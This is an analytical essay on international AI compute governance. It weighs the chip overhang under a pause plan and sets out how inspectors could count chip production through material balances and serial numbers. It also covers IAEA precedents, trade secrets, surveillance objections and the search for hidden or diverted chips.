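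Chips are only part of the overhang. A country that broke the agreement could also almost immediately start using the published algorithms the consortium had banned. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge to start an explosion would also grow during the 2030s.

Davidson concludes that the pause would become less stable, because a government that feared a secret explosion elsewhere might start its own first. Davidson also concludes that if the agreement failed, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than one without Plan A.

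How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make matters worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10 per cent and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, Plan A could cause it. The objection is therefore strongest for people who doubt that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion.

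Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, says in the Rodriguez and Cox interview that a renewed race might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as if nobody had paused. On the plan's own path, compute would be 100 times as high if the agreement failed around 2033, and 10,000 times as high if it failed in 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that the extra compute could easily make the outcome worse than having no slowdown.

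The proposal would make the growth reversible by building new data centres where the rival power could destroy them if the deal collapsed. The two sides would keep smaller reserves of chips, in roughly the same ratio as their stocks before the agreement. If this worked, the race would resume with about as much compute as there was then. Davidson doubts that governments would destroy the data centres. If they did not, the overhang calculation would apply.

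### Fewer chips and better methods

Davidson's alternative is to ban compute growth and fab construction, then raise AI's abilities slowly through software. This would leave much less unused capacity, making it easier to go slowly and to pause when necessary.

Davidson acknowledges two large drawbacks. Software progress is probably harder to oversee, since developers might have to rely on smaller models that reason in neuralese. Developers would also start with less capable AI assistants, because they wouldn't have enough compute to run very large readable models. He replies that people will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually, and could use the readable AI they already have to help.

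The other drawback is that better methods are more likely than chips to reach secret projects. Davidson suggests strengthening security and preferring methods that only work at large scale. Developers could also design software and hardware together, so that the best programs would run badly on a secret project's chips. These measures might delay a secret project, but a government with good engineers could adapt a stolen method to its own hardware.

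Davidson isn't sure whether progress through hardware or software is safer, and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't sure either. He argues that starting with software keeps more options open. Governments will learn over time whether inspectors can detect violations quickly, whether secret projects can survive, and whether anyone can align a neuralese model. If software progress proves too dangerous, they can build more chips, although this will take a while. If they start with hardware and then find that the deterrent doesn't work, they will have to destroy valuable data centres and fabs, which owners and citizens will resist.

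Software progress is harder to reverse than this argument assumes, because nobody can withdraw a method that researchers already know. The gains could also be very large. If methods improved 1.6-fold a year, a fixed stock of chips would have about 110 times the effective compute after ten years. At threefold improvement a year, the figure would be about 59,000, more than the whole increase in physical compute under Plan A. Because those gains would already be in use, they would not all be overhang, but a renewed race would still start from a much more advanced position.

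Software-first therefore requires the consortium to keep methods improving slowly, as does Plan A. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post illustrates the difficulty with a story. An Indian company publishes an incomplete description of a technique that makes its AI subtly smarter. An American agency with 200 staff receives complaints about it, as well as complaints about political bias and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the two countries' regulators make any progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. After several months, a test suggests that the technique may make AI systems more deceptive, and the president has to persuade other leaders to ban it.

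The commenter concludes that governments could at most halve the rate of algorithmic progress, and trusts them more to control chips, fabs and lithography machines. The story alone doesn't prove this, but a regulator of algorithms does have to judge which unfamiliar ideas are dangerous, whereas an inspector can count machines without understanding AI research.

Publishing the research wouldn't remove the need for those judgements. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post quotes Romeo Dean, a co-author of Plan A, as accepting that slowing algorithmic progress has to depend mainly on regulation rather than openness.

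"Plan A*", the variant that relies on scarce chips, avoids much of this problem because regulators wouldn't have to approve each method. Its proposer, who says he worked on the scenario as a Lightcone employee, guesses that it would gain 15 to 30 years. That guess depends on how much researchers need large experiments, and a breakthrough that worked on a few chips would defeat the plan.

The AI Futures Project would object that a chip shortage would affect safety research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers a uniform slowdown much less likely to succeed than Plan A, partly because harsh compute caps would apply to safety work as well. A consortium could reserve part of a small chip supply for safety research, but inspectors would then have to tell safety research from other research, as they would under Plan A.

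### What an early end would leave behind

The table compares the chip stock under six paths if the agreement ends after three, five or ten years. Each cell gives the growth in the stock. The number in brackets is how many times faster an intelligence explosion would be if each tenfold increase in compute made it five times as fast. The figures ignore worn-out chips and assume that nobody destroys any. Plan A's years run from the start of 2030.

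| Path | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with 1.6-fold growth from 2034 | 126x (29x) | 1,000x (125x) | 10,000x (625x) |
| Production grows fourfold until 2035, then 1.5-fold | 51x (16x) | 819x (109x) | 13,000x (750x) |
| No production cap, stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 16x (7x) | 98x (25x) | 9,500x (600x) |
| Stock grows 1.25-fold a year | 2x (1.6x) | 3x (2.2x) | 9x (4.8x) |
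| Production stays at the previous year's level | 2.8x (2.1x) | 4x (2.6x) | 7x (3.9x) |
| Factories only replace worn-out chips | 1x (1x) | 1x (1x) | 1x (1x) |

Plan A's figure for three years is slightly higher than Davidson's because he rounds the growth in compute down to 100-fold.

The ramp's disadvantage is greatest in the early years. After three years, Plan A leaves about eight times as much chip computing capacity as uncapped growth. After ten years, the two totals are almost equal. Uncapped growth might fall well below 2.5-fold a year in the 2030s, in which case Plan A would leave more capacity throughout.

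A halt that limited training but not chip production could also leave a large overhang. MIRI's draft doesn't cap production, so companies could keep buying chips to serve current models from monitored data centres. Demand would probably fall if developers couldn't train better models. If it didn't, the stock would grow as in the uncapped row, and a halt that collapsed after ten years would leave nearly as many chips as Plan A. A country that wants a freeze to be safe even if it collapses needs a production cap as well as a training limit. Even if production were held flat, the stock would reach seven times its original size after ten years, unless owners scrapped old chips.

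The ramp creates most of its risk before most of its benefit, because the chips arrive years before most of the alignment research is done. After three years of Plan A, the world would have far more chips, but AI would not yet have reached the level at which the plan expects it to do most of that research. After five years, AI might have only just begun it. After ten, the research might have succeeded, and what researchers had learned could outweigh the danger of a faster race.

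If a freeze fails after three years, the world has roughly the same chips as before and a little more safety research. If it fails after ten, people have done more research, and there may be a secret project with better methods. A software-first agreement that fails also leaves few chips, but everyone knows more about building powerful AI. If countries had dismantled the supply chain, after ten years they would probably have no working AI chips except any they had hidden or kept in reserve, and rebuilding the industry would take many more years.

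*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that countries should not build chips faster than they can verify how owners use them, which is a reason to start slowly. Suppose a consortium limited growth in computing capacity to 1.25-fold a year for three years while it tested inspections and the deterrent, then began Plan A's fivefold annual growth. If the agreement failed at the end of the third year, the world would have twice its original computing capacity, instead of the 126 times it would have had with Plan A's growth from the start. The slow start would delay the compute for larger readable models and AI researchers by three years, during which secret projects could continue and political support might fade.

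## Checking how many chips the factories make

A consortium that limits chip production can't rely on the manufacturers' totals alone to know how many chips the factories have made. It can make its own count from the records of the plants that an AI chip passes through on its way to a data centre, because each plant records what it receives and ships. These plants often belong to different companies in different countries. A company that hid chips at one stage would also have to explain the missing parts at the others.

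### From blank wafer to data centre

Inspectors first need a list of plants. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every plant that makes processors or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips, as well as the plants that test, package and assemble the chips. If inspectors couldn't track a plant's output, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, is a precedent for monitoring factories. As Scher and colleagues recount, the treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at certain former missile plants. Inspectors could guard the gates around the clock, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and sometimes X-ray it. But a tray of AI processors fits in a suitcase, so inspectors of a chip agreement would also have to count chips inside the factory.

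Inspectors would start by counting wafer starts, the blank wafers that enter production. Wafers travel through a fab in sealed boxes, usually 25 to a box, and each wafer is engraved with its own number. Inspectors could compare the fab's records with the sales of the companies that supply blank wafers. To tell AI wafers from the rest, they could check the masks. A mask is the template for one layer of a chip, and every design needs its own set. They could also check the lithography machine's log. An H100 is so large that the machine prints only one at a time, so the log should show about sixty exposures per wafer for each layer.

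The number of dies on a wafer depends on their size. A wafer holds roughly 60 H100 processors, each measuring 814 square millimetres. Dividing the wafer's area of about 70,700 square millimetres by 814 gives 86, but some of that area is lost because rectangles fit badly along a round edge and the fab leaves gaps for cutting.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is harder to check. The fab tests each die with fine needles and keeps the results to itself, and the share changes as engineers improve the process. A simple model shows how sensitive it is:

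yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

For a die of 8.14 square centimetres, 0.044 defects per square centimetre give a yield of 70 per cent. If the fab reduces defects to 0.040, yield rises to 72 per cent, and an outsider would have trouble detecting the change in the process. Companies also have some freedom in deciding which dies count as working. Nvidia switches off a few processing blocks in every H100, so a die with minor faults can still pass. A fab could report such dies as failures and use them in slower chips.

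The packaging plant tests the finished chips, and an independent laboratory could then measure the performance of a sample, as the American rule of January 2026 already requires for exports to China. With that measurement, the number of chips can be converted into H100-equivalents. The count ends when an inspector confirms that the chips have arrived at a registered data centre.

### A worked balance

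A material balance compares what went into a process with what came out. This example uses round numbers and assumes that the packaging plant spoils nothing.

| Stage | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | | 10,000 |
| Dies on the wafers | 10,000 × 60 | 600,000 |
| Working dies | 600,000 × 70% | 420,000 |
| Chips with two dies each | 420,000 ÷ 2 | 210,000 |
| Memory stacks | 210,000 × 8 | 1,680,000 |

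If the true yield were 72 per cent and the company reported 70, it would have 12,000 unrecorded dies, enough for 6,000 chips. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H100, so 6,000 chips matching the B200 would equal about 13,800 H100s.

This error is small for the growth schedule. Production would exceed the limit by 2.9 per cent, putting it about a week ahead of a schedule that rises fourfold a year, or 25 days ahead of one that rises 1.5-fold. The same chips would be a more serious problem in one secret data centre, where they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run, in about two days. Inspectors who only want to enforce the cap can therefore accept much larger errors than inspectors who also want to prevent secret projects.

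Counting memory stacks reduces the error. The 6,000 hidden chips would need 48,000 stacks, and inspectors at the memory factories would know how many stacks went to the packaging plant. If their count was accurate to 0.5 per cent, it could be off by 8,400 stacks, enough for only 1,050 chips. Inspectors could also count the bases that hold the parts together, since every chip needs one.

| What inspectors count | Assumed error | Chips the error could hide |
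|---|---|---|
| Working dies, from reported yield | 2 percentage points | 6,000 |
| Memory stacks | 0.5% | 1,050 |
| Packaging bases | 0.2% | 420 |

A cheating company would have to stay within the error margins of all three counts at once, so the most accurate count limits how many chips it could hide. The error rates are assumptions, and the consortium would have to find the real ones by trial.

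The obvious way to evade these counts is to report working chips as broken. A packaging plant that spoiled 1 per cent of its chips but reported 2 per cent could keep 2,100 chips, along with their memory and bases, and the counts would still balance. Scher and colleagues would close this gap by treating every broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

The same rule could apply to dies that fail at the fab. In the example, the company claims 180,000 failures but has only 168,000 to show. If it made up the difference with 12,000 pieces of scrap silicon, about one in 15 of the supposed failures would be fake. Inspectors who drew 67 at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, provided they could recognise it.

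The balance also depends on the counts coming from independent sources. A Taiwanese fab hiding chips would usually need help from a Korean or American memory maker. But China is trying to build a supply chain in which SMIC makes the processors and CXMT the memory, and the United States could combine Intel's fabs with Micron's memory and Amkor's packaging. A government that could give orders to every company in the chain could falsify all the counts together, so inspectors would need to take their own measurements in each plant. Chips that use no HBM would not appear in the memory count, so inspectors would have to rely on the wafer and packaging counts.

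### A number for every chip

Modern processors carry an identity number that the fab burns into them. According to nacicankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the fab usually does this during the wafer test by blowing a pattern of tiny fuses in each die. The pattern typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

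Nobody can restore a blown fuse. A forger could spoil a chip's number by blowing more fuses, but to change it into another valid number they would have to open the package and rewire the silicon with an ion beam. Rewiring thousands of chips would be slow and conspicuous, and laboratories can detect opened and resealed packages.

Inspectors could use these numbers to follow individual chips. Every number in the fab's record should later appear at a packaging plant, in a data centre or on a certificate of destruction. Each company could add a digital signature when it passed a chip on, so that if a chip disappeared, inspectors would know who had it last.

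An employee with access to the fab's database could delete the numbers of stolen chips. To make such changes detectable, nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a fingerprint of the record, a short code calculated from all the entries. If anyone later changed a single entry, the code would no longer match. The code reveals neither the numbers nor how many there are. The method is already common, and the internet's public log of website security certificates has used it for more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish the code soon, because a record from before any dispute would be more credible than one that appeared during it.

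The claim that TSMC has a complete record is nacicankaya's inference, but a reasonable one, since fabs use identity numbers to trace faults. TSMC's *Engineering Performance Optimization* describes extending the company's manufacturing control system from the fabs to the packaging plants, so that it manages each stage from wafer to packaged die. The description concerns quality control and doesn't mention identity numbers.

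A fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the record since publication, but not that the record was complete. nacicankaya thinks it far-fetched that a company would have left chips out before governments had any reason to want secret ones. That is a good answer for chips that already exist, but once a cap was in force, manufacturers and governments would have a clear reason to leave chips out. The main protection would then be the material balance, which reveals chips that never entered the record. Identity numbers only help inspectors find recorded chips that have gone missing.

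Inspectors also have to track chips from the factory to their owners. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, all from factories whose output was not secret. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone moving AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. States would update their registers of chips at least every 90 days, including serial numbers where available.

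### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses material balances to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It starts by defining a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

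At regular intervals the operator of a plant measures everything on site, and the agency checks the result against the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors have to decide whether these causes can explain the whole difference. This is difficult at a large plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and frequent interim measurements.

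The agency also tries to detect a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon. Its goal is to do so within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

A chip agreement could use the same approach. If it aimed to prevent training runs of 10²⁴ operations, a significant quantity might be 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete such a run in 29 days. About 435 of the two-die chips in the worked example would provide that much computing power. The two-point error in yield would hide almost 14 significant quantities, so inspectors who relied on yield would do no better than those at the plutonium plant.

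Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate, numbered objects, while the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is mostly dissolved in liquid. Inspectors could choose numbers at random from the fab's record and ask the owners to show them those chips. If 435 of the 210,000 chips were missing, a random sample of about 1,450 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

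The timing rules would carry over too. A finished chip only has to be installed before it can be used, so inspectors would need to check stocks at least monthly. They could check bare dies less often, since a thief would still need memory and a packaging plant. Wafers spend months in the fab, so the balance also has to include unfinished ones. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes three months to complete them has about 30,000 inside at any time.

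The comparison with plutonium fails because the amount needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve. If that number fell threefold a year while production grew fourfold, the share of output that inspectors could safely fail to account for would shrink 12-fold every year. An inspection system that was accurate enough in the first year of a production ramp might be far too inaccurate by the third.

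Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material once they leave the factory. Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, and inspectors can find traces of them by wiping surfaces with a cloth, but a stored chip gives off no radiation or telltale residue. However, a missing chip is much less useful after ten years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer.

The IAEA's experience shows that inspection on this scale is practical. Scher and colleagues note that the agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It also publishes design guidelines to help companies build plants that are easy to inspect. New fabs could be designed this way too, and under a fast growth schedule most fabs would soon be new.

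### What is ready

Inspectors could start counting chips with existing technology, but nobody has specified exactly how. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the factories and key supplies such as ASML's lithography machines, but they leave the methods, and the definitions of an AI chip and an AI chip factory, to annexes that don't yet exist. They say that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function, but also that inspectors could easily identify today's AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. Both can be true if inspectors see the designs or can open some of the chips.

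Their draft would also let the executive council cap production. The cap would be meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while stopping any country from building enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections as a way to check either that factories stay within a maximum number of chips or that they make only authorised designs.

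Koopmanschap and Barten give the most optimistic assessment. They expect that tracking every new chip from the fab, restricting transfers and halting production at fabs that inspectors can't track would be enough today to keep new chips under control. They are confident because so few plants make AI chips that governments could shut them all as a last resort. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or political obstacles.

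Production caps also get little attention in the eight proposals they compare. Six include tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include production caps. They classify neither proposal with a cap as including fab inspections, although the draft by Scher and colleagues does provide for monitoring at the fabs.

An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is more cautious. It concludes that most of the verification methods it reviewed need years of research and development, and it lists tracking the chip supply chain among the tasks that must start early. Physical inspection is the main exception, because inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately. Access can often make up for missing technology, and interviews and whistleblower protection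 could help check claims about chip production. For example, a worker's report of an extra shift packing unrecorded chips may be more useful than a better estimate of yield.

The technology that would reduce the need for visits is less advanced. A chip could report its location by answering signals from servers around the world, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted its secret key could fake that location. Designers have also proposed secure processors that would monitor an AI chip and destroy themselves if tampered with. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 nobody had built the best-known design, FlexHEG, or tested it against physical attack.

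Inspectors would also need to know that a fab had made each chip according to its approved design. An altered chip could distort the count by reporting a false identity number or running faster than its official rating. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford, examines how somebody could tamper with a chip between design and production. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection, so it recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

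Counting chips at the factory avoids the hardest problem in verifying AI agreements, which is proving what a computation did without revealing the secrets in it. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Factory inspectors only have to establish how many chips were made and how powerful they are.

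### Trade secrets

Even a basic count gives inspectors information that manufacturers want to hide. An inspector who knows how many wafers entered a fab and how many working dies came out can work out its yield and so learn a good deal about its costs. Shipping records show how many chips each customer has ordered, which Nvidia would not want AMD to know. China has another reason for secrecy, because the US could use accurate figures for SMIC to judge how well American export controls were working.

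Inspections would add to the risk that chipmakers' secrets are stolen. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process. According to nacicankaya, investigators found that the suspects had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from company screens. Foreign inspectors with similar access would be obvious targets for recruitment by intelligence services.

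Harack and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, because the openness that lets a state prove it is complying may also make it less secure. A researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a scheme that is reasonable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola.

Inspectors can count chips without knowing the temperatures, chemicals or machine settings used in a fab, so they could work mainly where wafers enter and dies leave. The plant could cover its screens and limit inspectors' cameras to the doors and storage areas. Inspectors would still need some access to masks and machine logs to tell AI chip wafers from others, and companies would probably resist that most.

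Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral verification bodies and ways to share data while protecting its contents. In a simple version, the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant would each send encrypted totals to a computer that all sides had examined. The computer would report only whether the totals agreed within the permitted error. No inspector would need to see the yield, but everyone would have to trust the computer and check that the totals matched what was in the plants.

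Combining several months or several fabs in one report would also keep the yield of any particular process confidential, but combining months would delay the discovery of missing chips. If inspectors saw only half-yearly totals, a company could divert chips in January and have them running long before anyone noticed a discrepancy in July.

Governments would also dispute the nationality of inspectors, especially for Taiwan, where Chinese officials in TSMC's fabs would be hard for anyone to accept. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. A technical body could inspect chip fabs under a similar arrangement, with staff acceptable to Taipei, but Beijing would then have to trust inspections that excluded its own people.

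As a fallback, the treaty notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that states could ban all production of new AI chips if monitoring proved infeasible. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that fabs had closed or were making something else, which would expose fewer secrets, but the world would lose any benefits the new chips could have brought.

### The surveillance objection

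Critics argue that a system able to control the world's AI chips would require intrusive surveillance and give enormous power to whoever ran it. They reject the comparison with uranium, which governments can guard without watching the people who use the electricity it generates. AI chips are general-purpose, so checking for dangerous uses means inspecting their users' work, and no known technology can detect those uses while keeping everything else private. A government with authoritarian ambitions could keep such a system for its own purposes, and the critics think this risk could be greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent.

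Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's rules resemble the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that sell them register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also show that they can prevent theft, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have similar duties, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Alexander thinks Plan A would be easier to enforce than the drug rules, because there are fewer chip factories and they belong to larger companies.

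He admits that the medical rules are a nuisance. Doctors fill in more forms and argue with pharmacists, and patients miss prescriptions or face severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the inspections. He roughly guesses that Plan A will move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. His first estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

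Alexander also points out that the United States has already introduced some of what critics fear. The January 2026 rule on exports to China includes checks on customers' identities and on physical security, and he doesn't recall any of Plan A's critics objecting to it.

The reply is convincing for factories. Counting chips would require close inspection of a few dozen plants, and the government would learn nothing about what anybody did with a computer. The reply is weaker for data centres, where Plan A would have inspectors verify which programs were running. A medicines regulator knows who received a drug, but a regulator of AI computing might also learn what users were working on. A production cap doesn't require checking which programs are running, although most plans that include a cap would add it.

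Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, which he compares with a 30 per cent yearly fall in the price of computing. His guess covers the cost of regulation, but a cap low enough to restrict production would also raise prices by making chips scarce. The comparison with medicines is closer here than he suggests, because the US government limits yearly production of Adderall and other drugs in the same legal category, and patients have struggled to fill prescriptions when demand exceeded supply.

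Drug regulators can also tolerate more diversion than chip regulators could. America's opioid epidemic grew while manufacturers and pharmacies were subject to registration, inspection and production limits. Those rules were still worth having, because each diverted pill does limited harm. If a few thousand diverted chips were enough to train a dangerous model, governments would be under pressure to keep tightening the rules for factories and chip owners.

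Alexander accepts that Plan A would restrict freedom. It would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and might tax consumer hardware for a time. He also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt only the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and drop the requirement that companies publish their research so that others can compete.

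## Chips outside the count: old stock, diversion and secret factories

Factory inspectors can only count chips that pass through known factories after the agreement takes effect. A state or firm could get undeclared chips in three ways. It could fail to report chips made before the agreement, divert new chips from a declared factory or on their way to a data centre, or build a secret factory.

Old chips are a one-off problem, because nobody can make more of them after the agreement starts. Diversion could continue for as long as the factories run, and could grow as they expand. Setting up a secret factory would be much harder than hiding old chips or diverting new ones, but inspectors would have no records to check it against.

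### Finding the chips that already exist

Public information already shows who owns most AI chips. Using Epoch AI's databases, Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that researchers have identified the owners of 15.7 million out of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

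Knowing who owns a chip is easier than knowing where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and other local documents to find data centres. The sites it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips. But Epoch AI was looking for large sites with good public records, and governments could find many more by demanding invoices and electricity bills.

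Plan A depends on those powers. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario's search, which starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. These companies publish their purchases, and their suppliers publish the matching sales. Within a year, the search accounts for the chips of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators can't trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal data centres that hold half of the missing 1 per cent. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

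Accounts of the plan give different figures for how much would stay hidden, partly because they measure different things.

| Share of world AI computing capacity | What it describes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Existing chips that the two governments could not locate | Astral Codex Ten |
| 0.5% | Sales still untraced after the satellite search | Hamamoto |
| 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) | What China could divert if it began a year before the deal and did it well, without giving the US clear evidence | A comment under *Additional Research for Plan A* |

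The comment's median estimate for China's diversion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers it later. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of the world's capacity, that capacity is about 280 million, and the median is about 0.5 per cent of it. The 1.5 per cent in Astral Codex Ten's account would be 4.2 million, about a fifth of all the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Even a very successful search would therefore miss a project that is huge by the standards of 2026.

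These figures come from models, since no government has tried such a search. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain.

### What a search could detect

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each detection method works as a site gets smaller. They assume a site draws about one kilowatt per H100, including cooling.

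| Method | 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | 100 H100s (0.1 MW) | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No permission |
| Aircraft and drones | The same signs in more detail | Same difficulty as satellites | Same difficulty as satellites | Access to the airspace |
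| Electricity records | 335 to 1,325 data centres use at least this much | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 do | Millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts | Help from power companies |
| Company records and informants | Many staff, permits and invoices | Fewer | Very few | Varies |

They don't rank the methods, but they consider satellites most useful as a first filter for sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Other methods can then confirm what the satellites find. Electricity records alone would produce many false alarms, for example from cryptocurrency mines, which also run computers day and night. US officials have identified 137 of these mines.

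The limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one open-source study. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Nobody had deliberately hidden the sites in that test. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tried to hide one, other countries could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, also describes data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide, because of their size and power demand.

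More efficient chips will make these limits less useful. Satellites detect cooling equipment, which depends on a site's electricity use rather than its computing capacity. If performance per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, a 10-megawatt site with chips five years newer than the H100 would have the computing capacity of about 54,000 H100s.

A large secret project would still be hard to hide. At the H100's efficiency, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw 1,500 megawatts. With chips five times as efficient, they would draw 300 megawatts, which is 30 times the draw of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. Splitting the chips among smaller buildings would make them harder to see from above, but it would also involve more technicians, landlords and electricity accounts, any of which could lead investigators to the project.

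### Diversion so far

The largest known diversion of AI processors began with a seemingly ordinary factory order. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips. American rules had barred TSMC from making such processors for Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

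The Washington think tank CSIS later reported that more than two million of these dies had reached Huawei, while SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million. If each has about 0.4 times the processing performance of an H100, they amount to 0.8 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, provided Huawei can get enough memory to use them all.

A perfect count of TSMC's wafers and dies would not have uncovered this. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but not who would end up with them. To catch a similar case, inspectors would have to follow the dies to the packaging plant and on to a data centre, and buy some finished products to take apart.

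Smugglers have also taken complete chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that they had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or 3.3 per cent of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide. With the TSMC dies, the total is 1.5 to 1.9 million, or 7 to 9 per cent of world sales. Plan A's search would have to do several times better than the export controls have.

All estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It attributes the uncertainty partly to a lack of resources at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms, although its workload grew considerably after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

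Chinese developers also use chips that never enter China. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that they get round the controls by renting computing capacity over the internet. A secret project could do the same, so inspectors would need to know both where chips in third countries were and who was using them.

Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to diversion under a treaty. It may exaggerate the problem, because most countries never had to register AI chips or report their resale, and a buyer in China could use smuggled chips without hiding them from the Chinese authorities. Under a treaty, both the sale and the use would be illegal. It may also understate the problem, because a government that wanted to cheat could order its own companies and customs officers to help, and few private smugglers can count on such help.

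### How growth changes the problem

Rapid growth makes hidden old chips a smaller share of the total and makes diversion more serious. The example below starts with a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.5 million are hidden. The stock grows fourfold a year, ignoring chips that wear out. The last column shows the largest share of production that inspectors could lose each year if the loss must never exceed 3 million H100-equivalents.

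| Year | Total stock (millions) | Hidden old chips as share of total | New production (millions) | 1% of production (millions) | Tolerable loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1.5% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 400 | 0.38% | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.094% | 1,200 | 12 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 6,400 | 0.023% | 4,800 | 48 | 0.063% |
| 4 | 25,600 | 0.0059% | 19,200 | 192 | 0.016% |
| 5 | 102,400 | 0.0015% | 76,800 | 768 | 0.0039% |

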